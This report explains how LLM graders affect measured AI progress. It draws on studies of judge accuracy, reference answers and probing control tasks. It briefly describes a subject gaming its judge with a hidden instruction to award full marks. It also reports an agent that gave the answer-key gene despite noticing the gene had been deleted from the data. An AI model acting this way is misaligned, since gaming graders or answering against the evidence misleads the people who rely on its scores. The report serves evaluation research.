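# When the Grader's Own Competence Inflates Measured Progress in AI Evaluations

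## How models came to grade other models

In an AI evaluation, researchers give a model a set of tasks and score the quality of each output. For decades, either a short computer program or a person did the scoring. Since about 2023, the grader has often been a second AI model, usually a large language model (LLM) of the same general kind as the one being tested.

In this report, the *subject* is the thing being scored, most often a model but sometimes an explanation or a research tool. A *grader* is any model whose output helps determine the subject's score. Graders have different strengths and weaknesses, and newer ones keep replacing older ones, so a score can change for reasons unrelated to the subject.

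### Answers that a short program cannot check

The simplest scoring rule is exact match, in which a program awards a point if the model's answer is identical to a stored correct answer. GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, is scored this way because every answer is a single number. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, or published sets of test tasks, from 2018 to 2024 and found that 81.3% used exact match and 40.7% used nothing else. Exact match costs almost nothing to run, gives the same result every time, and doesn't depend on how capable the grader is.

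Checking a model's output against a stored answer stops working once a question has many good answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example about the US Federal Reserve. The first question, about what happens to the money supply when the Fed buys bonds, is multiple choice, so a program can check the letter. The follow-up is a request to explain how this affects the user's daily life, with three examples. Thousands of different replies would be acceptable, and no single stored answer can represent them all. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text, so a good answer in different words scores badly. Zheng and colleagues judged these measures ineffective for open-ended questions.

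Short-answer tests can also miss differences that users notice at once. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, LLaMA-13B scored 47.0, and Vicuna-13B, the same model after further training on user conversations, scored 52.1. On open-ended questions marked out of ten, they scored 2.61 and 6.39. GPT-4 gave those marks, so the comparison relies on the method it is used to support, but human readers also tended to dislike LLaMA-13B's open-ended answers.

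People can read any answer, but grading by hand is slow. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on professional work such as reports, spreadsheets and slide decks, and had experts from each occupation compare the results blind with a human professional's version. One comparison took more than an hour on average, and the design called for nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks. At that rate, grading a single model requires about 2,000 expert hours, roughly one person's working year. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce published machine-learning research from scratch. An expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt, while the paper's model grader did it for about $66.

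Human grading, the alternative to using a model, was slow and expensive, and it is also less reliable than its reputation suggests. The *GDPval* experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time. Human grading is often poorly documented too. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers that used people to evaluate longer texts and found that only around half included the guidelines the evaluators worked from.

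### Four jobs for a grader

The most familiar grader is a *judge*, which reads an answer and returns a verdict, a mark or a preference. To mark a school essay, a judge receives the essay question, the pupil's text and a rubric (written marking instructions), and returns a score such as 4 out of 6. The research institute RAND tested five language models as graders on several datasets, including the PERSUADE collection of student essays. In several cases, a model with a single rubric was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders.

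A *simulator* reads an explanation of a model or component and predicts what that model or component will do. The component might be one neuron in a language model, which produces a number, its activation, for each fragment of text the model processes. Given the description "responds to names of months" and a passage of text, the simulator guesses the neuron's activation for each fragment. The description is the subject of the evaluation, and it scores well if the guesses track the real activations. OpenAI had GPT-4 write and score descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in the older model GPT-2.

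A *reward model* is a grader whose scores are used to select a model's outputs or to train the model that writes them. For example, it can choose the best of four drafts of a cover letter. *JudgeBench* (2024) explains that a reward model typically scores each response separately, and the response with the higher score wins. A general-purpose model can also select outputs. In one *GDPval* experiment, a GPT-5 judge picked the best of four attempts at each task.

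The last kind of grader is the *simulated user*, which may never give a mark. In a customer service test, one model plays a bank's customer, with instructions about who the customer is and what has gone wrong, while the agent under test tries to fix the problem. The score may depend only on whether the account ends up in the right state, but a competent agent can fail if the simulated user leaves out which card payment is in dispute. Customer service tests now count towards prominent public rankings. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks AI models, replaced one such test, τ²-Bench Telecom, with another, τ³-Bench Banking, in its main index in June.

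### Marks, comparisons and reference answers

A judge can mark one answer at a time, which is *pointwise* grading, or choose the better of two answers to the same question, which is *pairwise* grading. MT-Bench, built by Zheng and colleagues, can use either. It has 80 questions in eight categories, from creative writing to mathematics, and each question has a follow-up. In the pointwise version, GPT-4 marks every reply out of ten, and the tested model's score is the average of its 160 marks.

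Pairwise grading suits small differences because the judge sees both answers, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so 10 models make 45 pairs and 100 models make 4,950. The order of the answers can also affect the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two very similar answers and then swapped them, its verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases, and most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. To correct for this, they asked for a verdict in each order and counted a win only if both verdicts agreed.

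Pointwise grading avoids the need to pair answers and order them, but it has no fixed scale. A 7 from one judge may not mean the same as a 7 from another, and Zheng and colleagues warned in 2023 that absolute scores would probably fluctuate more than pairwise results if the judge model changed.

Either kind of judge can work with or without a *reference answer*, a solution to compare the response with. Without one, the judge has to work out the correct answer itself, and may fail. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 verdicts. Failures fell to 6 when GPT-4 was told to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when it was given a reference answer.

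GPT-4 had written those references itself, in a separate step, without seeing the answers it was comparing. It could solve problems that it could not grade, because seeing a wrong solution misled it. This method does not help when the judge cannot solve the problem, because the reference will also be wrong. *PaperBench* uses a standard that comes from outside the judge. One of each paper's original authors helped write its rubric, and the 20 rubrics together contain 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements.

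### Agreement with humans

Before relying on a grader, researchers normally check its verdicts against human ones. They collect human verdicts on a sample of outputs, run the grader on the same sample, and count how often the two agree. If the verdicts are numerical scores, they compute a correlation instead.

A check on MT-Bench made model judges respectable. Six models answered the benchmark's questions, and 58 human graders, mostly graduate students, cast around 3,000 votes on which answers were better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human on 85% of first-turn comparisons, while two humans agreed with each other on 81%. Chance agreement would be 50%. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%, against 33% for chance.

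These are good results, but they depend heavily on which models are compared. Agreement between GPT-4 and humans ran from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% where one model was far better than the other. The six models ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, so many of the comparisons were easy. Comparisons between two leading models released around the same time fall at the harder end of that range.

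Later benchmarks also compared automated graders with human ones. The automated grader for *GDPval* agreed with experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than experts agreed with one another, and Patwardhan and colleagues still recommended human experts. For *PaperBench*, Starace and colleagues built a separate test of judges from submissions that people had graded. They reported F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls both when a judge passes bad work and when it fails good work. Random verdicts scored 0.49, a judge running on GPT-4o-mini scored 0.59, and the judge they adopted, running on o3-mini, scored 0.83. They expected judges to keep improving and the benchmark's scores to become more reliable as a result. But a change of judge can also change the score of an unchanged submission.

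In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) gathered published comparisons between model judges and humans. They found moderately high correlations for overall quality, but median correlations near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *LLJ Cards* that correlation with a chosen reference metric captures only one aspect of a judge's validity. An agreement rate also doesn't show whether a judge's errors are mostly too lenient or too harsh. Two judges may each match humans on 85% of answers and still give quite different totals if one tends to pass weak answers and the other to fail good ones.

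### From one benchmark to common practice

Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, credit Zheng and colleagues with coining the term "LLM-as-a-judge", though several other groups were trying the idea at around the same time. Yang and colleagues examined 3,334 papers on text generation from four language technology conferences and found that the share using a model judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. The share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the whole period. Mei and colleagues found a steeper fall in human evaluation of longer texts at ACL, a large conference, from about two thirds of the relevant papers in 2023 to 44% in 2025.

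In the data of Yang and colleagues, papers with a model judge were 1.28 times as likely as other papers to report human evaluation too, after adjusting for year, task and venue. This suggests that models did not simply replace human evaluators. However, only 16% of the 2025 papers, or about a third of those with a model judge, compared the judge with humans. By December 2024, the same research community had already instructed referees in its reviewing guidelines to ask for such validation.

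By 2026 the practice had spread to the social sciences, as Chehbouni and colleagues note, and to the public rankings that companies and journalists follow. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of *GDPval*, called GDPval-AA, which uses models instead of experts as graders. At first a single judge, Gemini 3 Pro, compared outputs in pairs, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The later version, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, uses a panel of judges and sets one model's rating at 1600 to fix the scale.

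On 6 August 2026, Artificial Analysis upgraded the grader models behind its main index. The ranking of models stayed largely the same, but scores rose slightly "due to improved grading robustness". The release also included a new version of the banking test, which may have contributed to the rise. Both were changes to the evaluation, so scores could rise without any developer improving a model.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, call this problem the *evaluator-replacement ambiguity*. When a result shifts after a change of judge, the new judge may be more capable, it may have different biases, or the software may parse its verdicts differently. The new judge's accuracy alone doesn't show which of these caused the shift. The company announced the new graders in the August update, so the cause was on record. More often, a laboratory replaces its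 model and the people who run the benchmark replace the grader during the same months. If the next score is higher, it is hard to tell whether the model or the grader improved.

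## What a score measures when the grader has abilities of its own

An evaluation score depends on the subject, the grader and the items, which are the questions or texts that make up the test. Writing the score as S(subject, grader, items) helps show which of the three has changed.

Suppose a laboratory saves a model's answers to 100 questions and gives the same saved answers to two judges. The *grader effect* is the difference between the two scores:

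S(subject, new grader, items) − S(subject, old grader, items)

The subject's answers are identical in both terms, so they can't explain the difference. If the new judge adds five points to every model's score, the gaps between models stay the same, and anyone who knows about the increase can subtract it. If it adds nine points to one model and two to another, the grader effect also differs between subjects, which is called an *interaction*, and no single adjustment will restore the old comparison.

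Educational testing has a standard model of graders without interaction, many-facet Rasch measurement. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to people and models rating summaries:

log-odds of the next higher mark = quality of the summary − severity of the rater − severity of the criterion − difficulty of that step on the scale

Each rater has a single severity that applies equally to every summary. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which uses a similar model for hate speech ratings, explains that in this tradition the data have to fit the model. If they do, researchers can estimate quality separately from severity, and it no longer matters which rater did the rating.

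*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measures the interaction between system and judge. Nine judges marked answers from 42 systems, each a model with a particular prompt, and Anand split the variation in marks into parts due to the system, the item, the judge and their combinations. Adding questions averages out the luck of individual questions but doesn't reduce the interaction between system and judge, because a judge that favours one system does so throughout the test. On MT-Bench, this limited a single judge to a reliability of 0.60, where 1 is perfect, however many questions it marked. With only the six current-generation judges, the limit was 0.80. The limit rose to 0.99 when judges compared answers in pairs, so the problem comes from marking answers one at a time, not from model judges in general.

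The size of the grader effect also depends on the task. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), the choice of judge explained 44% of the variation in scores for summarisation but under 1% for machine translation.

### Three routes from competence to score

A grader's competence is its ability to do what the grading requires, such as following a proof or predicting a neuron's activations. This competence can affect a score in three ways.

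The most familiar way a grader's ability affects a score is *recognition*, in which a more capable grader detects quality already in the output. A weak judge may fail a correct but unusual proof that a stronger judge would pass. Recognition can also lower a score, since the stronger judge may spot an error that the weak one missed.

A grader can also supply content that the subject did not provide. Suppose a simulator receives the description "something to do with calendars" for a neuron that responds to names of months. It may guess the months from its own knowledge, and the vague description will get the credit. One check is to score the simulator without the description. That score is the *no-information baseline*, and the *uplift* is the score with the description minus this baseline.

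Finally, a grader can *improve* the output by selection or training. Suppose a model writes four drafts, each with an independent 60% chance of being correct. Choosing one at random gives a correct answer 60% of the time. A perfect selector picks a correct draft whenever there is one, which is about 97% of the time (1 − 0.4⁴). The final answers are better, but the model that wrote the drafts hasn't changed. To measure the grader effect when the grader selects, researchers have to hold the drafts fixed instead of the final answers. If the grader trains the model, they have to hold the starting model and training procedure fixed.

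### Bias, noise and gaming

Scores can also change for reasons other than competence. Bias is a consistent shift in scores caused by something irrelevant, such as an answer's length or its place in a pair. Random noise is variation in a grader's verdicts on the same input. Gaming occurs when the subject's output exploits a weakness in the grader, for example by including a hidden instruction to award full marks.

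Noise is the easiest to identify because repeated verdicts average it out, but repetition doesn't remove mistakes that recur. Yang and colleagues, who named the evaluator-replacement ambiguity, had Qwen3 judges vote several times on each pair of answers in LLMBar, a test designed to be difficult for judges. The judges' errors had a correlation of at least 0.94 across votes, so taking the majority vote barely helped.

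A judge's bias is harder to separate from its competence because upgrading the judge often changes both. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, the smallest Qwen3 judge changed 32% of its verdicts, while the more accurate MiniMax judges changed 12–15%. Across eight judges, higher accuracy correlated strongly with fewer changed verdicts.

A judge can also give consistent verdicts without being competent. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, using small edits to scientific claims. Some edits changed only the style. Others made the claim too strong for its evidence, such as changing "may improve performance in this basin" to a claim about all basins. Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. At settings where the judges kept their verdict on about 94% of the style edits, they changed it on only 32% of the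 edits that should have changed it.

Gaming differs from all of these because the subject initiates it. A judge's competence affects scores even if the subject did not tailor its answers to a judge. If a stronger judge detects a trick, the score falls only for the subject that used it, which is an interaction between judge and subject.

### The arithmetic of a pass-or-fail judge

The simplest case to calculate is a judge that passes or fails each answer. Its *true-pass rate* (TPR) is the share of correct answers that it passes, and its *false-pass rate* (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it passes. If a fraction t of the subject's answers is correct, the expected score is

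q = TPR × t + FPR × (1 − t)

Take 100 answers, of which 60 are correct, so t = 0.60. Four judges with different error rates would give these scores:

| Judge | True-pass rate | False-pass rate | Share of verdicts that are right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 74% | 0.50 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.20 | 86% | 0.62 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.40 | 81% | 0.73 |
| D | 0.95 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.59 |

Judge A passes 42 of the 60 correct answers and 8 of the 40 wrong ones, for a score of 50. Judge B passes more of the correct answers, so replacing A with B raises the score by 12 points. Judge D is right more often than B because it passes three more correct answers and six fewer wrong ones, but replacing B with D lowers the score by 3 points. Replacing B with C raises the score by 11 points, although C is right less often than B.

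A new judge raises the score if the extra correct answers it passes outnumber the extra wrong answers it rejects, so a rise or fall in the score doesn't show whether the judge improved. A score can also be exactly right by accident. In this example, a judge that passes 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones would give the correct score of 0.60, despite failing 12 correct answers and passing 12 wrong ones.

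Real judges can err much more often in one direction than the other. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten required points. The model gave credit for 10.4% of the points that were missing and denied credit for 0.1% of those that were present. These errors made the average total 0.46 points higher than a perfect judge would have given.

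The same judge can also overstate the scores of weak subjects and understate those of strong ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. It overstates any true accuracy below 75% and understates any above it. A subject that answers 20% of questions correctly would score 42%, and one that answers 95% correctly would score 87%.

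Differences between subjects also shrink. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a rearranged form of the formula, q = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × t. The judge multiplies every real difference by TPR − FPR, which statisticians call Youden's J. If a subject's true rate rises by 10 points, its score rises by 5 points with judge A and by 9 with judge D, the better judge.

For this reason, *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends choosing judges by a rescaled version of J. In 75% of 100,000 simulated choices between three judges, this method picked the judge that best preserved the true ranking of five models, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy.

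These calculations assume that a judge has the same error rates for every subject, which isn't always true. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade two models' answers to biology questions. J was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B, where the judge was little better than chance. In mathematics, the difference was not statistically significant. Researchers who know both error rates can solve the formula for t, but rates measured on one model's answers may be wrong for another's.

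### Control tasks: did the probe read it or learn it?

Researchers who study the internals of language models faced a similar problem before model judges became common. To find out whether a model's internal representation of a word contains its part of speech, they train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts "noun", "verb" and so on from the representation. The representation is what's being tested, and the probe is the grader. If the probe does well, the representation may contain the part of speech, or the probe may have learned to work it out from its own training examples.

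Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell whether a probe's accuracy reflects what the representation encodes or the probe's own ability to learn the task. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label from the 45 part-of-speech tags used in the real task and kept it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be labelled a past-tense verb. Because the labels are random, the probe has to memorise them word by word. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

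A linear probe can only weight and add up the numbers in a representation. When applied to ELMo, an early language model, it scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, a gap (or selectivity) of 26.0 points. A more powerful probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The more powerful probe could learn almost any labelling, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo.

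Ranking by selectivity instead of accuracy also reversed the order of two ELMo layers. With the linear probe, the first layer had higher accuracy than the second, 97.2% to 96.6%, but the second had higher selectivity, 31.4 to 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which gives the probe a shortcut.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) advised the opposite, that researchers should always use the most accurate probe available. In their view, a representation contains a fixed amount of information about grammar, and an imperfect probe can only underestimate it. They also objected that control tasks penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language.

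They accepted a strange consequence of their argument. If the original sentence can be recovered from the representations, those representations contain all its information. A perfect probe would then find exactly as much grammar in them as in the raw text, and we would learn something about language but nothing about the representations.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, used the same mathematics to defend the original distinction. They broke down a probe's prediction error, or loss, as follows:

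loss = uncertainty of the labels − information in the representation + the probe's own error

Label uncertainty is the same for every probe. A low loss can therefore come from either a rich representation or a probe that has learned the task well, and the loss alone doesn't show which.

Control tasks also have limits. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompts a language model scored 74.48% on random labels, which made it appear to be the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the paper suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe, since the representation may also contribute.

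Researchers still use the method, and they now design the control around the shortcut that worries them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a chain of reasoning would work when patched back into a model. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The control therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis still outperformed this control.

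### Information that depends on the reader

The dispute about probes is over what it means for a representation to contain information. In Claude Shannon's classical theory, an encrypted message about the enemy's plans contains information about those plans, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But the message is almost useless to a reader with limited computing power and no key. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) therefore defines information relative to the reader.

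They describe a reader by a family V, the set of prediction methods it can use. H_V(Y | X) is the smallest average loss that any of those methods can achieve when predicting Y from X. H_V(Y | nothing) is the smallest loss without X. The *usable information* in X is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

A larger family still includes all the old methods, so neither term can increase. Both may decrease, and usable information rises or falls depending on which decreases more.

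Usable information rises when the reader gains the ability to decrypt the input. Suppose Y is "yes" or "no" with equal odds, and X is the encrypted answer. A reader that can't decrypt X has a loss of 1 bit with or without X, so the usable information is zero. If the reader's family of predictors grows to include the decryption method, the loss with X drops to zero while the loss without X stays at 1 bit, so the usable information rises to 1 bit.

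Now suppose that 90% of the answers are "yes" and X states the answer. A crude reader can assign only three probabilities: 0%, 50% and 100%. Because the penalty for being certain and wrong is infinite, its best choice without X is 50% every time, which gives a loss of 1 bit. With X, its loss is zero, so the usable information is 1 bit. A more flexible reader can also assign 90%, which cuts the loss without X to 0.47 bits. Its loss with X is also zero, so the usable information falls to 0.47 bits. X is the same in both cases, but the flexible reader predicts better without it.

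Graders usually know more than the odds of each answer, because they also see a question or a passage of text. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) extended the theory to a reader that already has some background B. It measures H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, X), which is how much X helps the reader predict Y beyond what B already provides. When probes were given the plain word as background, ELMo's first layer beat its second by only 0.02 bits for broad parts of speech, compared with 0.04 under the usual method of subtracting the plain word's result.

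Uplift works the same way. A simulator might score 50 without a description and 80 with it, an uplift of 30. A stronger simulator might score 75 and 90, an uplift of 15. With the stronger simulator, the description's raw score is 10 points higher, but its uplift is half as large. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that the value can even be negative for a single item, because a model sometimes predicts better when it ignores the input.

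### Three difficult cases

Suppose a chemistry examiner deciphers terrible handwriting and finds a correct answer that a colleague had marked as unreadable. This is recognition, because the answer was on the page, and if the pupil had written something wrong, the examiner would have read that instead. The higher mark better measures the pupil's knowledge of chemistry, though not the pupil's ability to communicate.

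Another pupil writes that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain "because of the pressure". The examiner knows that air pressure falls with altitude, fills in the rest of the explanation and gives full marks. This is supply, and a pupil who believed that pressure was higher on mountains could have received the same mark for the same words. An equally vague answer from someone who has misunderstood is a better control than a blank page. The examiner would give a blank page zero, so the whole mark would count as uplift and the problem would stay hidden.

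In practice, a grader trying to recognize the right answer can end up supplying it. An examiner who expects the word "mitosis" may read it into a scrawl that says "meiosis". Knowing the right answer then raises both the true-pass rate and the false-pass rate, and measuring the rise in false passes would require a sample of badly written wrong answers.

The hardest case is an explanation that only one reader can decode. A string of symbols might let one simulator predict a neuron perfectly but mean nothing to any other model or person. The simulator fails without the string, so the uplift is real and the content did come from the explanation, but the uplift is zero for every other reader. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a milder version, in which a representation holds a lot of information about a property but encodes it in such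 a complicated form that little of it is usable.

Xu and colleagues found something similar in methods for removing sensitive attributes, such as race or gender, from data. On three datasets, the methods hid the attribute from the kind of network they had trained against, but other kinds could still extract it. Whether the string of symbols is a good explanation depends on who has to use it, and it's useless if people need to check the model.

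### Does a score belong to the subject or to the pair?

Some researchers conclude that a score describes a subject and a grader together. Hewitt and Liang compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. The argument has four premises. By definition, the grader's output helps determine the score. Anand and Fiedler provide evidence for the next two, that replacing the grader can change the score of identical outputs and that the change can differ between subjects. The fourth, which is disputed, is that nothing apart from the graders determines which of them is right. If all four are true, a score is incomplete unless it is reported with its grader.

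An obvious reply is that some graders are more accurate instruments than others. When two thermometers disagree, we don't conclude that temperature is a joint property of the room and the thermometer. In the four-judge example, 60 answers were correct regardless of which judge marked them. Judge D's score was within one point of the true score, and judge A's was off by ten. Pimentel and colleagues take this view of probes.

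The reply succeeds when an answer is right or wrong independently of the grader and someone can check which. In that case the disputed premise is false, and the grader effect is a measurement error that researchers can estimate and reduce. Even so, replacing judge A with judge D would raise the score by nine points even though the answers hadn't changed, so the new score would be more accurate but not comparable with the old one.

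The reply is much weaker for explanations. An explanation is useful to the extent that it helps a reader, and different readers need different amounts of help, so there is no single true rate of usefulness for them all to measure. Choosing the most capable reader doesn't solve this, because that reader may need the explanation least. Researchers have to decide whose understanding they care about before they can say which grader measures usefulness better.

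## Judges of answers and what they can recognise

When an answer is objectively right or wrong, a judge's mistakes are measurement errors, and the natural remedy is a more accurate judge. A judge's accuracy depends heavily on whether it could have answered the question itself.

### Checking an answer and finding one

Some answers are far easier to check than to find. Splitting 8,633 into two smaller factors takes a while by hand, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 89 × 97 works. A judge can therefore grade some answers that it couldn't have produced. It can check others only if it already knows the relevant facts. If a model explains how an accounting standard treats short-term leases, a judge that doesn't know the rule can only go by how convincing the explanation looks, or by how closely it resembles the one the judge would have given.

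Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, measured how much this matters. They collected 160 business and finance questions, written with experts in those fields, and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200, and three analysts marked each of the 1,200 responses correct or incorrect. The researchers removed the roughly 13% of responses on which the analysts reached no clear verdict, then used five of the six models as judges. They split each judge's verdicts by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

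In the pairwise task, the judge chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. The figures below are Cohen's kappa, which measures how closely the judge agreed with the analysts. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Judge answered correctly: no reference | own reference | human reference | Judge answered incorrectly: no reference | own reference | human reference |
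|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, every judge graded better on the questions it had answered correctly itself. GPT-4o's agreement with the analysts fell from 0.78 to 0.30 on the questions it had got wrong, and Phi 4 was no better than chance on those.

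Giving GPT-4o a human-written solution raised its agreement with the analysts on the failed questions from 0.30 to 0.83, so its low agreement came mostly from lacking the answer rather than from the questions being harder to grade. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the analysts worked from the same solutions and were told to treat them as correct, so part of the agreement came from the shared solutions.

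An overall agreement rate can hide this weakness. A judge whose verdicts are right 95% of the time on 90 questions it can answer and 60% of the time on 10 it cannot would have an overall rate of 91.5%. But if two leading models both answer the 90 easier questions correctly, they can differ only on the other 10, where the judge is little better than chance. Krumdick and colleagues warn that a weak judge's verdicts become less informative as the gap widens between the judge and the stronger model it grades. Their judges date from 2024, and newer models can answer much harder questions, but benchmark builders also write harder questions once models have mastered the old ones.

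A stronger judge may reduce one kind of error more than the other. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), which tested judges on short factual questions, the better judges seemed to agree more with people because they marked fewer correct answers wrong. If a new judge passes more correct answers but the same share of wrong ones, it raises strong subjects' scores more than weak subjects', because strong subjects have more correct answers that the old judge could have missed. The judges in that study also tended to be lenient and had trouble with vague answers.

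### What a reference answer adds

A reference answer saves the judge from solving the problem, but only if the reference is correct. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4 references they checked in MT-Bench were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 used the right formula but dropped a minus sign and got an area of 0, then said that the three points lie on a line and form no triangle. The correct area is 3, so a judge that followed this reference would fail every correct answer.

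Reference answers written by the judge itself help mostly on questions it can already answer. On questions GPT-4o could answer, its own reference raised pairwise agreement from 0.78 to 0.86. On questions it couldn't answer, agreement fell from 0.30 to 0.16, but the margins of error are wide enough that this may not be a real decline.

A good reference can make up for a weaker judge, though a stronger judge still makes better use of the same reference. When judges marked one answer at a time, Qwen 2.5 7B with human solutions had a kappa of 0.63. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, had 0.47 with no reference and 0.52 with a reference it wrote itself. Qwen's advantage mostly disappeared in the pairwise task, where it had an F1 of 0.85 with human solutions, against 0.82 for GPT-4o with no reference and 0.86 with its own. Given the same human solutions, GPT-4o reached 0.95.

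Reference answers written by GPT-4o worked nearly as well as human ones once a person had confirmed that they were correct. Subtly wrong references made judges mark many correct answers wrong, and could do more harm than a reference answer to an unrelated question, which the judges largely ignored. Judges occasionally detected the error in a wrong reference and overruled it, but most verdicts that departed from a wrong reference were mistakes, such as claiming that two different answers matched.

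*Graders Should Cheat* (2025) extends the idea by giving graders any privileged information that would help, including marking guidelines for the specific problem. With this help, weaker models could rate stronger ones, and on Olympiad-level mathematics the graders came close to human experts.

Even when the reference answer is perfect, the score still depends partly on the judge, which has to recognise the same answer in different words or notation and decide whether a missing detail matters. In *Judging the Judges*, some judges even rejected answers that matched the reference word for word.

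A judge with an answer key may also reward answers that match the key when the task calls for something else. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested AI agents on 18 questions about single-cell biology, each with a dataset to analyse. They then edited the data to support a different answer but left the answer key unchanged. In one run, they deleted the relevant gene, PECAM1, from the data. The agent noted that it was missing but still answered PECAM1, as "the only option left", and the benchmark gave it full marks.

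Two model judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, read the question, the original key and a summary of each agent's work. They rated a run that followed the reversed data above one that didn't in only 12% and 10% of comparisons, respectively, counting ties as half. The judges did what their instructions and the key implied, so these low figures don't simply reflect a lack of ability. When Zhang and Li asked them to grade whether the answer followed from the data, the figure rose above 70%. A more capable judge following the original instructions might have enforced the outdated key just as strictly.

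### Larger judges and newer judges

Most evaluators get a more capable judge by choosing a larger model or a newer release. Yang and colleagues compared both approaches, using four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model, from M2 to M2.7. They ran all eight judges on four datasets and used two models from other developers, GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro, for comparison.

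The datasets test different things. LLMBar has 419 pairs of answers chosen to mislead judges. PandaLM has 894 ordinary pairs from many subjects, and the Chatbot Arena sample has 1,997 pairs on which members of the public had voted. In Judge's Verdict, judges give one of three marks to each of 200 answers to technical questions.

| Dataset | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Most accurate judge |
|---|---|---|---|
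| LLMBar | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

On LLMBar, the smallest Qwen3 judge was no better than guessing, while the largest was far more accurate. On PandaLM, a judge with nearly 19 times as many parameters as a smaller one did no better. The larger judge also scored lower on Judge's Verdict, though with only 200 items the difference could be chance.

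Yang and colleagues tested each step along the two routes by taking the items that only one of the two neighbouring judges got right and checking whether the upgraded judge was right on significantly more of them. After correction for 18 tests, only the step from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B was significant. It raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7% and produced a smaller gain on Chatbot Arena. No step between MiniMax releases changed pairwise accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points, and none was significant even before the correction. Scores could still change at these steps, because equally accurate judges can err in different directions.

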